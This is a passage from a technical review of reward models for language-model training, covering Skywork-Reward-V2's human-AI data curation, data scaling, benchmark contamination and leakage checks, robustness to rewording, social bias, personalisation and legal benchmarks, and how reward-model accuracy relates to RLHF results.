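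This left 26 million accepted pairs and 14 million rejected ones. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the accepted labels, and with the reversed label for 92% of the rejected pairs. If both rates hold for the whole collection, about 41% of the original public labels contradict a careful human judgement. This estimate is rough, but it would explain why adding unchecked pairs helps so little.

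The filter depended heavily on the new reward models. When the two first-generation Skywork models replaced them, people agreed with only 71% of the accepted labels and 60% of the reversed ones.

### Which steps made the difference

Liu and colleagues ran most of their tests on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million pairs with their original labels did not improve on the starting model. They also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets. The best of these models averaged 69.4% on the seven benchmarks, and a model trained on all the datasets averaged 68.9%.

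The next table shows how the average benchmark score changed during the first stage. "Flipped" means the team also trained on the pairs it had rejected, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

| Treatment of the pairs | Start | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0% | 70.5% | 72.5% | 72.2% |
| Filtered without human labels | 71.0% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
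| Filtered without human labels, rejects flipped | 70.5% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 74.5% |
| Filtered with human labels | 71.0% | 74.0% | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| Filtered with human labels, rejects flipped | 73.0% | 77.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |

By round 8, human labels added about 5 points without flipping and more than 8 with it. Flipping helped only when the filter used human labels, presumably because the filter without them rejected too many correctly labeled pairs. Flipping also helped at full scale. The experimental Skywork model, trained on both the accepted and flipped pairs, averages 88.6%.

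Tests on the first round alone show roughly what each part contributed. Filtering by language models added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs improved the result by 0.9 points.

How the annotators worked mattered even more. The average rose from 71.0% to 71.4% when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1% when they had the notes, and to 74.2% when they had the full rules and tools. Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gains of 0.1 and 0.4 points could be chance. The 3.2-point gain with the full rules and tools is much too large to be chance.

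One result casts some doubt on the idea that language models can't do this work alone. When all the language models that labelled data for the project are combined into a single judge, they average 86.0% on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the released 8-billion-parameter model. Labels from judges that good should have led to a higher score than the 74% in the table. The mismatch probably arose because the team added much stronger language models towards the end, including some that could search the web. If so, human guidance may have helped so much partly because the early judges were weak, and a team starting today might need less of it.

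Good labels made even a fairly small dataset effective. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early version, beat INF-ORM on the six benchmarks available at the time. Adding more data then brought diminishing returns. The first stage ended at 79% with about a million pairs, and the released model reached 86% with 26 million. If the two figures are comparable, each doubling of the data added about 1.5 points. Another doubling would take 26 million more pairs, and the team had already used most of the popular public datasets.

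### More data helps with facts more than with taste

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of data quantity directly. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net upvotes as the chosen one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured the loss on twelve other test sets as training went on.

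On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent replies that miss the point, the loss fell steadily at every model size. On the six tests with verifiable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on some and got worse on the hardest, and the smallest model improved on none. On tests of subjective preference, which included PPE's votes, the loss soon levelled off or rose for every model.

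Style explains part of this. Early in training, a model picked the chosen answer in 82% of pairs where it was the longer one, but in only 57% where it was the shorter one. As training continued, accuracy rose on the second kind of pair and held steady on the first, so the model relied less on length. This lowers its accuracy on the votes somewhat, because Arena voters tend to prefer longer answers. After the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the votes, but further training data still did not help.

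The Stack Exchange pairs were more useful as preparation for training on other data. Training the largest model on them before the small HelpSteer2 dataset added 8.3 points on PPE's coding pairs and 7.2 on its maths pairs, but only 1.9 on its human votes. The researchers' highest score on the votes, with the correction for style, was 68.9% after a second round of training on about 800,000 pairs.

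WorldPM and Skywork used very different data, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In Skywork's results, the same base model went from 62.2% to 77.3% on those votes. WorldPM learned from forum users' votes on forum answers, and nobody checked the labels. Skywork's pairs consist mostly of chatbots' answers, like those in PPE, and its filter removed many contradictory labels. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial patterns such as formatting.

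The source of the labels matters even when the number of pairs is the same. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. It matched 62.8% of PPE's votes when trained on Stack Exchange, 60.2% when trained on Quora and 55.1% when trained on Reddit. Training only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board worked as well as training on pairs from the whole site.

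Real votes are the best public training data for predicting votes, but not for most other tasks. Of the 39 datasets that Liu and colleagues tested, a set of 100,000 Arena votes produced the reward model with the highest accuracy on PPE's votes, 69.4%, but that model averaged only 61.7% over the seven benchmarks. Arena's proprietary model predicts recent votes more accurately than Skywork's, which suggests that training on many more votes would help further, although Arena's model is also bigger.

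More data should therefore keep improving reward models at recognising correct answers, especially when the models are large, although developers can often check such answers with a program instead of a reward model. For questions of taste, WorldPM shows that more forum votes cannot replace labels from the people whose preferences the model has to predict. Wang and colleagues likewise expect progress on these questions to come from better annotation rather than larger datasets.

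### The gap between base models

The data is only part of the explanation. Models of similar size trained on it score about the same up to 4 billion parameters, but above that they differ by as much as 10 points.

| Base model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 74.0% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1% | 69.1% |
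| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 77.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 75.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 82.8% | 76.9% |

In an extra experiment, Gemma 2 made a jump between 2 and 9 billion parameters similar to Llama's at 8 billion. Llama's jump is therefore unusual only compared with Qwen3, and the result that needs explaining is how little the larger Qwen models gained.

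Qwen does not seem to be a worse starting point in general, since Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the training runs by Malik and colleagues. The learning rate may have suited Llama but not Qwen3. Liu and colleagues trained all their final models with a rate of 0.000003, although in development they had used a third of that for the 8-billion-parameter models. The larger Llama and Gemma models may also have memorised more of the training data, which would inflate their scores if any test material had leaked into it. Neither explanation has been tested.

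The base model clearly affects how much a reward model gains, but the data made a large difference with every base that has a comparison. Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B model on the old Skywork pairs for their patterning study, and it scores 66.9% on RM-Bench. Skywork's model, trained from the same base on the new data, scores 86.1%. The two teams used different training settings, but settings alone are unlikely to account for 19 points.

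### What is public

Nobody outside Skywork appears to have repeated the whole process, and the data needed to do so isn't available. Liu and colleagues have released the weights of all eight models, but they recommend the experimental one, trained on all 40 million pairs, only for research and other non-production uses. The Qwen3 versions have an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and the Llama versions have Meta's licences.

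Skywork has also published the 80,000 pairs it started with, but not SynPref-40M. Readers asked for the dataset and code on the Hugging Face page for Liu and colleagues' paper, but had received no reply there by May 2026. The paper later appeared at the ICLR conference under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

Other researchers can test the finished models, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) does by comparing the Llama and Qwen3 versions to see how biases vary with the base model. Such tests can show whether the models are good, but not whether the human labels, the filtering or something else in the data is responsible. A smaller replication should be affordable, because the human labels cost somewhere between $8,000 and $80,000 at the reported rates, and 290,000 curated pairs would be enough to test the main claim.

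### Whose preferences the labels record

Skywork's annotators followed a guideline for each pair rather than simply picking the answer they liked. They prioritized objective and uncontroversial questions and discarded pairs they couldn't settle. About 75% of the pairs in the collection are objective. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may miss minority preferences.

The benchmarks also favour checked labels, because only one of the seven consists of ordinary users' votes and most of the others test for correctness or compliance with a rule. The 3.2-point gain from giving annotators search engines and language models is therefore mainly evidence that checked labels teach a reward model to recognise correct answers. It is weak evidence that they help it predict what people like.

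People who relabelled gold pairs without language models agreed with the gold label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. The disagreement could be ordinary variation, since two people working under identical conditions often agree no more than that. It could also mean that the rules lead annotators to choose answers they otherwise wouldn't.

The model's score of 77.3% on PPE's votes is the best evidence that its training labels reflect ordinary preferences. The model also agreed with people on 81.2% of an in-house test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, but that test set may reflect the same standards as the training labels because it comes from the same company.

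A test of personalised answers gave a much worse result. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used 291 comparisons in which people had a clear preference and one answer drew on stored details about the user. People chose the personalised answer 45.0% of the time, so always choosing the other answer would have been 55.0% accurate. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B chose the personalised answer 81.1% of the time when its input included the stored details, and its accuracy was just 52.9%. Without those details, it chose the personalised answer only 19.6% of the time, and its accuracy rose to 58.8%.

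Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly 6 points because there were so few comparisons, and personalised answers are probably rare in the training data. But the reward model favoured them far more strongly than people did. Annotators also couldn't use a search engine to find out whether someone wants a chatbot to bring up what it knows about them.

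## Do high scores carry over to new tests?

High scores only partly carry over to new tests. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages about 17 points more than the first-generation model of the same size on the seven benchmarks that were public when Skywork released it, but only 3 to 4 points more on two tests from 2026. The version built on Qwen3-8B scores lower than the Llama version on all seven older benchmarks but higher on both new tests. Leaked test data could explain some of this, but there is no direct evidence that RM-Bench leaked into the training data of the models that score over 90% on it.

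### How a score can end up too high

The best-documented overlap between training and test data is in Skywork's 2024 preference pairs. Some of their prompts came from Magpie, a method that gives a language model an empty chat template so that it makes up the user's request. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Lambert searched these prompts for runs of at least seven words that also appear in RewardBench's prompts. The search found 673 matches against the benchmark's 2,985 items, although it may have counted some items more than once. Nearly four fifths of the matches were maths and coding problems. Lambert's best guess is that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote the prompts, on some of the same text. Skywork then removed 4,957 pairs, about 6% of the total, according to its card for the cleaned dataset.

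A reward model trained on comparisons of good and bad solutions to a programming problem should judge two new solutions to that problem more accurately, even though the shared prompt doesn't reveal which is better. In this case the advantage seems to have been negligible. In the scores Liu and colleagues published with Skywork-Reward-V2, the 8-billion-parameter model got 92.5% on RewardBench when trained on the original pairs and 93.1% when trained on the cleaned pairs. The 27-billion-parameter model also scored half a point higher with the cleaned pairs. However, reworded copies of test prompts may have survived the cleaning, and the base models could have been trained on the prompts too.

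Benchmarks also share sources. RewardBench and RM-Bench both use HumanEval's coding problems and XSTest's safety prompts, and PPE and JudgeBench both use questions from MMLU-Pro. Prior exposure to one source can therefore raise a model's scores on several benchmarks.

Developers can overfit to a benchmark without training on it. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) describes explicit and implicit overfitting as risks of fixed, public test sets. If a team compares many training runs on one and keeps the best, part of that run's lead is luck. Suppose 20 runs are equally good, each score has a standard error of 1.1 points (about right for RewardBench 2), and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the runs are tested on the same items. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average, so the top-scoring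 run should score about 1.5 points too high (1.87 × 1.1 × √0.5).

Liu and colleagues used human-labelled pairs rather than benchmarks to choose their own models. But they advise other developers to watch benchmark scores and stop adding data once another million pairs raises the scores by less than about 0.3 points. Tuning to benchmarks this way could account for a point or two, far less than the gains of 2025.

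### Gains on RewardBench and elsewhere

In Liu and colleagues' comparison of 31 open reward models, the rise on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% carried over to one newer test. The table below averages the published scores of two groups of older models, six that scored 81% to 85% on RewardBench and eleven that scored 92% to 95%.

| Benchmark | Lower group | Higher group |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 82.6% | 93.7% |
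| RewardBench 2 | 53.8% | 74.0% |
| PPE, human votes | 61.1% | 60.8% |
| PPE, verified answers | 57.9% | 61.1% |
| RMB | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| RM-Bench | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| JudgeBench | 61.2% | 64.1% |

The higher group leads by 20 points on RewardBench 2, by 3 points or less on four other tests, and not at all on human votes. Leaving out QRM-Gemma-2-27B, whose scores on some tests seem to come from a mistake in running it, changes these gaps by little more than a point.

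The RewardBench 2 result is evidence against simple memorisation. Malik and colleagues released the benchmark after these models came out, and most of its prompts are new, so what the higher group had learned worked on unfamiliar questions. But it didn't extend far beyond the kinds of judgement that the two RewardBenches test. Most models in the higher group are Skywork's own or close relatives, so the table largely reflects the strengths of one training recipe.

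In the same comparison, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of only 0.03 with accuracy on PPE's votes. Recognising a refusal or an off-topic answer may have little to do with predicting which of two decent answers a Chatbot Arena visitor will choose, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that either test is flawed.

### Did test data leak into the 2025 models?

Zhilin Wang (2025) argues in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that the Skywork-Reward-V2 scores look too good to be true. The experimental version set a record on every benchmark, even though models that scored high on one had rarely scored high on another. It also came close to o3-mini on JudgeBench's reasoning problems without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all the test pairs had been public since October 2024, and Skywork has not released its training data. Wang, the first author of the HelpSteer papers,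 works on competing models, but the post includes a test that others can repeat.

In JudgeBench's 154 knowledge pairs, the prompt includes an instruction to repeat the letter of the final answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. The answers still included the final choice, so a reward model that judged the content should have done about as well as before.

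| Skywork reward model | Original | After deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, experimental | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First generation, 8B, original pairs | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First generation, 8B, cleaned pairs | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The original first-generation model came out before JudgeBench and still lost about 5 points, so a drop of that size is not a sign of leakage. The repeated letters probably just make an answer's conclusion easier to find. The experimental model lost 8 points more than the others, or about a dozen pairs, which suggests leakage but could still be partly chance. The standard Llama version lost no more than the rest.

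Nobody seems to have published a similar test for RM-Bench, so the evidence of leakage there is circumstantial. The Llama version beats the Qwen3-8B version by 10.2 points on RM-Bench, its widest lead on any of the seven benchmarks. The Skywork model's unusual agreement with the labels that Land and Bikel flagged as suspect is also consistent with leakage.

Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched the prompts and answers for shared runs as short as five words, used a language model to filter out coincidental matches, and found no real overlap. Searches like these can miss paraphrases, and outsiders can't repeat them without the data. A more direct test would be to write new pairs by RM-Bench's method and see whether the 2025 models score as well on them.

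### The same questions in other words

A reward model can score lower on a new test because the task is harder, because the test uses different criteria for the better answer, or because the model's skill does not extend to unfamiliar material. Only the last is a failure to generalise. One way to isolate this failure is to keep the old questions and labels and change only the wording.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes were mild, such as paraphrasing, adding typos, or putting spaces around punctuation. Others were meant to mislead the models, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of correct code and "# good" after every line of faulty code. They tested ten leading reward models of the time, of which seven were classifiers and three were generative.

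All ten models lost accuracy, and some of the adversarial changes pushed models below 50%. In one example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 reversed its preference after a rewording that changed a few words but kept the meaning. The clearest result came from swapping the answer formats in RewardBench's maths pairs, where the right solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". The swap cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so that model had evidently relied partly on the box.

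Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models, one in the standard way and one with an added penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently.

| RewardBench category | Standard: original | Standard: changed | Loss from paraphrasing alone | With penalty: original | With penalty: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 66.4% | 57.7% |
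| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the overall drop in accuracy in every category, although training had used only paraphrases and the test included many other changes. It also lowered accuracy on the original wording by 2 to 6 points. In safety, the model with the penalty was less accurate than the standard model even on the changed text, so its smaller drop there is not an improvement.

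The losses from paraphrasing and from the format swap are good evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the content hardly changes. Some of the other changes also make the task harder. For example, one shifts every letter of the prompt 13 places in the alphabet, and a model that can't decode it has to judge the answers without the question. The study predates Skywork-Reward-V2, so it can't show whether better training data has made reward models less sensitive to wording.

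Translation changes the wording more drastically. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja and colleagues, 2024) translates RewardBench into 23 languages and finds that reward models do worse outside English, especially in languages with less text to train on. Better translations raise the scores, so some of the drop comes from translation quality. The rest could come from a failure to generalise or from poor ability in the language, and the benchmark can't separate the two. The gap may well persist in newer models, since over 95% of the pairs in Skywork-Reward-V2's collection are in English.

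### Social bias and moral judgement

RewardBench scores say little about some kinds of social bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* turns existing tests of safety, morality and stereotyping into preference pairs and runs 27 models on them. These are the results for the five it studies most closely:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Safe or unsafe answer | Moral or immoral action | Ethical reasoning |
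|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.0% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 92.8% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.5% | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.0% | 75.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2% | 84.0% | 95.1% | 72.1% |

INF-ORM has the highest RewardBench score but is not the best on any of the other three tests. Across the 24 models with published RewardBench results, that score correlates with accuracy on the labelled social tests at 0.80. But the 24 range from models that do worse than guessing to former leaders, and a range that wide makes a high correlation easier to get.

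The study tests for stereotypes by comparing sentences that fit a stereotype with sentences that contradict it. Models with higher RewardBench scores more often prefer the sentence that contradicts a stereotype about race (correlation 0.56) or religion (0.52). For gender the correlation is −0.37, which could be chance with 24 models. Leading reward models tend to avoid racial and religious stereotypes but favour those about gender and occupation, so an average over the four categories can look neutral even though the models are biased in each one.

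This is mainly because the two tests use different standards for which text is better. Few preference pairs are about stereotypes, and RewardBench was not designed to measure them. One part of the stereotype test counts irrelevant text as better than a coherent but stereotypical sentence. Four of the five models choose the stereotypical sentence in 87% to 95% of those pairs, which may reflect a sensible preference for text that makes sense.

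The study also shows that a score can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. INF-ORM picked the morally acceptable action in 39.4% of one set of short everyday scenarios. When the prompt stated what kind of action to look for, its accuracy on the same scenarios was 99.6%. The low score was therefore mostly due to the missing instruction, not an inability to recognize acceptable actions.

### When the best answer depends on the person

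*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what a prompt asks for. Each of its 1,097 items pairs one question with four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote a prompt to suit each answer, plus two paraphrases of every prompt. In an item about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suits a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a prompt that asks for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

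Every answer is the best one for its own prompts and a wrong choice for the others. A reward model that always scored the same answer highest, whatever the prompt, would therefore get exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on best-of-4. This means a general preference for longer or more formatted answers gives no advantage.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
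| Qwen3-235B as judge, ranking all four answers | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |

URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, scores less than a point below the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on pairs, although its average on the seven older benchmarks is 16 points lower. Zhou and Li also checked whether a scorer ranks the four answers in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked them consistently 58% of the time, while the much larger Qwen3-235B judge did so only 16% of the time.

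When paraphrasing a prompt changes how a model ranks the answers, the model has failed to generalise, because the request is the same. The low accuracy is harder to interpret, because Zhou and Li don't report how often a person would pick the intended answer. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people checked only a fifth of the items, so the highest achievable accuracy could be well below 100%. Reasoning is the hardest domain for the classifiers, probably because two correct derivations of the same result can differ little in style.

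Unlike RMGAP, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does not give the reward model the user's preferences. Its questions, on the arts, lifestyle and society, come from a dataset that records what each person wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them, giving 2,830 pairs. Five annotators graded every answer from 1 to 5. The chosen answers averaged about 4.9 for meeting the user's wishes, and the rejected ones about 1.5.

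| Scorer | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B | 64.8% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 62.1% | 70.8% | 67.9% |

No model scores above 76%, and Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation. But the models were not shown the user's history, and nobody can reliably meet wishes they have not been told about, so the highest achievable score without it must be below 100%. Ma and colleagues withheld the history because ordinary reward models have not learned to use it and do worse when given it. The models score above 50% partly because what one user wants overlaps with what makes an answer good for anyone. The rejected answers were also slightly worse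 in general, with average grades of 4.3 to 4.7 for relevance, accuracy and helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

The benchmark therefore defines the better answer differently, so a low score on it is not evidence that a model fails to generalise. The models' ranking is more informative. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which averages 65% on the seven older benchmarks, beats the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model by 2.6 points over all pairs. The Skywork models with 1 and 8 billion parameters are less than 2 points apart on this benchmark, compared with 13.5 points on the older benchmarks.

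### A specialist field

Legal questions test whether a reward model can judge answers in a subject that its training data hardly covers. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 preference pairs in Chinese, on tasks that range from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. About 30 language models wrote the answers. Legal annotators wrote the marking criteria, a program or a language model applied them, and a person then had to confirm each preference. In a repeat check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed about 80% of the time.

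| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 75.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as judge | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 67.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that general preference training transfers poorly to law. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models are each 2 to 4 points more accurate than their own base models prompted as judges. Much of the difference between the two reward models comes from their base models. Qwen3-8B beats Llama 3.1 8B by 8.3 points when both are prompted as judges, and the reward model built on Qwen3-8B beats the one built on Llama 3.1 8B by 7.3 points.

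Missing knowledge also lowers the scores. When Huang and colleagues gave judges a reference answer, Qwen3-14B rose from 77.8% to 86.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 86.9% to 91.8%. For those judges, much of the shortfall came from the task being harder. The reward models were not tested with reference answers, so their errors could come from trouble with the law or the language, or from a failure to apply what they had learned about good answers.

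### What became of the 2025 gains

RMGAP and LegalRewardBench both test the two leading versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 and a first-generation model, so we can see how much of the improvement carried over to these tests.

| Test | First generation, 8B | V2, Qwen3 8B | V2, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven older benchmarks, average | 69.1% | 79.3% | 85.8% |
| RMGAP, pairs | 64.7% | 70.0% | 68.0% |
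| LegalRewardBench | 67.0% | 78.1% | 70.9% |

The Qwen3 version leads the first-generation model by 10 points on the older benchmarks, 5 on RMGAP and 11 on LegalRewardBench. The Llama version leads it by 17, 3 and 4 points. Leaked or memorised test data would produce a drop like the Llama version's, but there are other explanations. Llama's weakness on LegalRewardBench seems to come mostly from the base model. RMGAP is in English, but its answers differ in style, not correctness, so it doesn't test the skill behind the Llama version's largest leads.

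Human votes do not resolve this question either, because *DualEval* tested only the Qwen3 version on its recent Arena votes. The most useful additional evidence would be scores for both versions on a set of right and wrong answers in English, written after July 2025.

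## Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

A more accurate reward model trains a better language model only up to a point. Reward models with very low accuracy tend to train poor language models, and accuracy is a good predictor of how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. Among decent reward models, though, accuracy doesn't predict the outcome of RLHF well. In one set of 17 training runs, reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good language models, and some with higher scores produced worse ones.

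### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues tested nine of the reward models in PPE by training a language model with each. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena. Llama generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank, using the same draws for all nine reward models. They then trained Llama on these pairs with DPO, so the runs differed only in the reward model used to pick the pairs.

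For six days in September 2024, Arena visitors compared the nine trained models with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. Arena scored each model from their 12,190 votes. A model that scores 38 points higher than another wins about 55% of comparisons between them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 before training.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's verified answers | Arena score after training | Change |
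|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 | +11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 | −6 |

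Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the last four reward models made no measurable difference. Training with the best one, Athene-RM-70B, closed about three quarters of the gap in Arena voters' ratings between the 8-billion-parameter model and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these results better than any other measure the researchers tried. Of the nine reward models, the two Athene models had the highest accuracy and were used to train the two best language models. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when the researchers rated each reward model by its accuracy on the kinds of prompt where it did worse, instead of by its average accuracy. They suggest that a language model can exploit a reward model's weakness on any kind of prompt during training. For example, if a reward model overvalues long code, it will often score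 the longest program highest, and the language model will learn to write long programs.

Average accuracy on verified answers was a weaker guide, with a correlation of about 0.6 with the Arena scores in the table. InternLM2-20B-Reward was more accurate on verified answers than its 7-billion-parameter version but produced a language model that scored 31 points lower. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models in PPE had almost no relation to the Arena score of the language model trained with it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked them almost as the voters did, but training with it brought no gain. Only accuracy on single comparisons matters here, as in best-of-N sampling.

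The correlation of 0.80 is probably too high, because it is the highest of many the researchers calculated. With nine reward models, even a correlation chosen in advance would have a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.96. Accuracy on Arena votes also had an advantage as a predictor, because Arena supplied most of the training prompts and all the final judges. When the researchers corrected the Arena scores for style, the correlation with accuracy on votes fell slightly, and the correlation with accuracy on verified answers did not change.

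RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the performance of the language models trained using the reward models. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models for their high RewardBench scores, and a narrow range makes any correlation unstable. Still, by 2024 the benchmark did not help in choosing among the top reward models.

### Best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts performance in both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-N sampling, a version of Tulu 3 8B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including tests of maths, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of the answers they selected. Among the benchmark's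 domains, factuality was the best single predictor, and maths predicted results well in both maths and coding. The 113 models ranged from weak to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but few benchmarks have shown a link this strong on so many models.

The training experiment gave a very different result. The researchers trained the same Tulu model once with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, unlike DPO, the language model writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version that Tulu's developers had trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The data for that version was also used to train some of the reward models.

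The weakest reward models trained weaker language models. Among reward models scoring 49.8% or higher on RewardBench 2, the language models' results levelled off near 60.3, and a reward model scoring 68.5% was no more useful than one scoring 49.8%. Part of this plateau may come from the method, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model, which hides any decline later in training.

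Results dropped sharply when the reward model did not match the training run. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did worst, even though it and Tulu derive from the same base model. Reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs also did badly, because PPO used prompts from Tulu's collection. Changing the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model did not close the gap. Some of the affected reward models scored near the top of RewardBench 2, so a developer who chose by score alone could have ended up with a worse language model.

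The experiment doesn't explain why lineage matters so much, and a shared lineage doesn't guarantee that the language model will improve. In PPE's experiment, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B came from the same Llama family as the language model it was used to train, but the language model didn't improve.

### Does a better-matched test predict more?

Liu and colleagues similarly checked RM-Bench, using the four Tulu 2.5 classifiers from their comparison with DPO and the four language models trained against those classifiers with PPO. Accuracy on RM-Bench correlated at 0.55 with the language models' results in maths, coding and safety (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for accuracy on RewardBench (p = 0.51).

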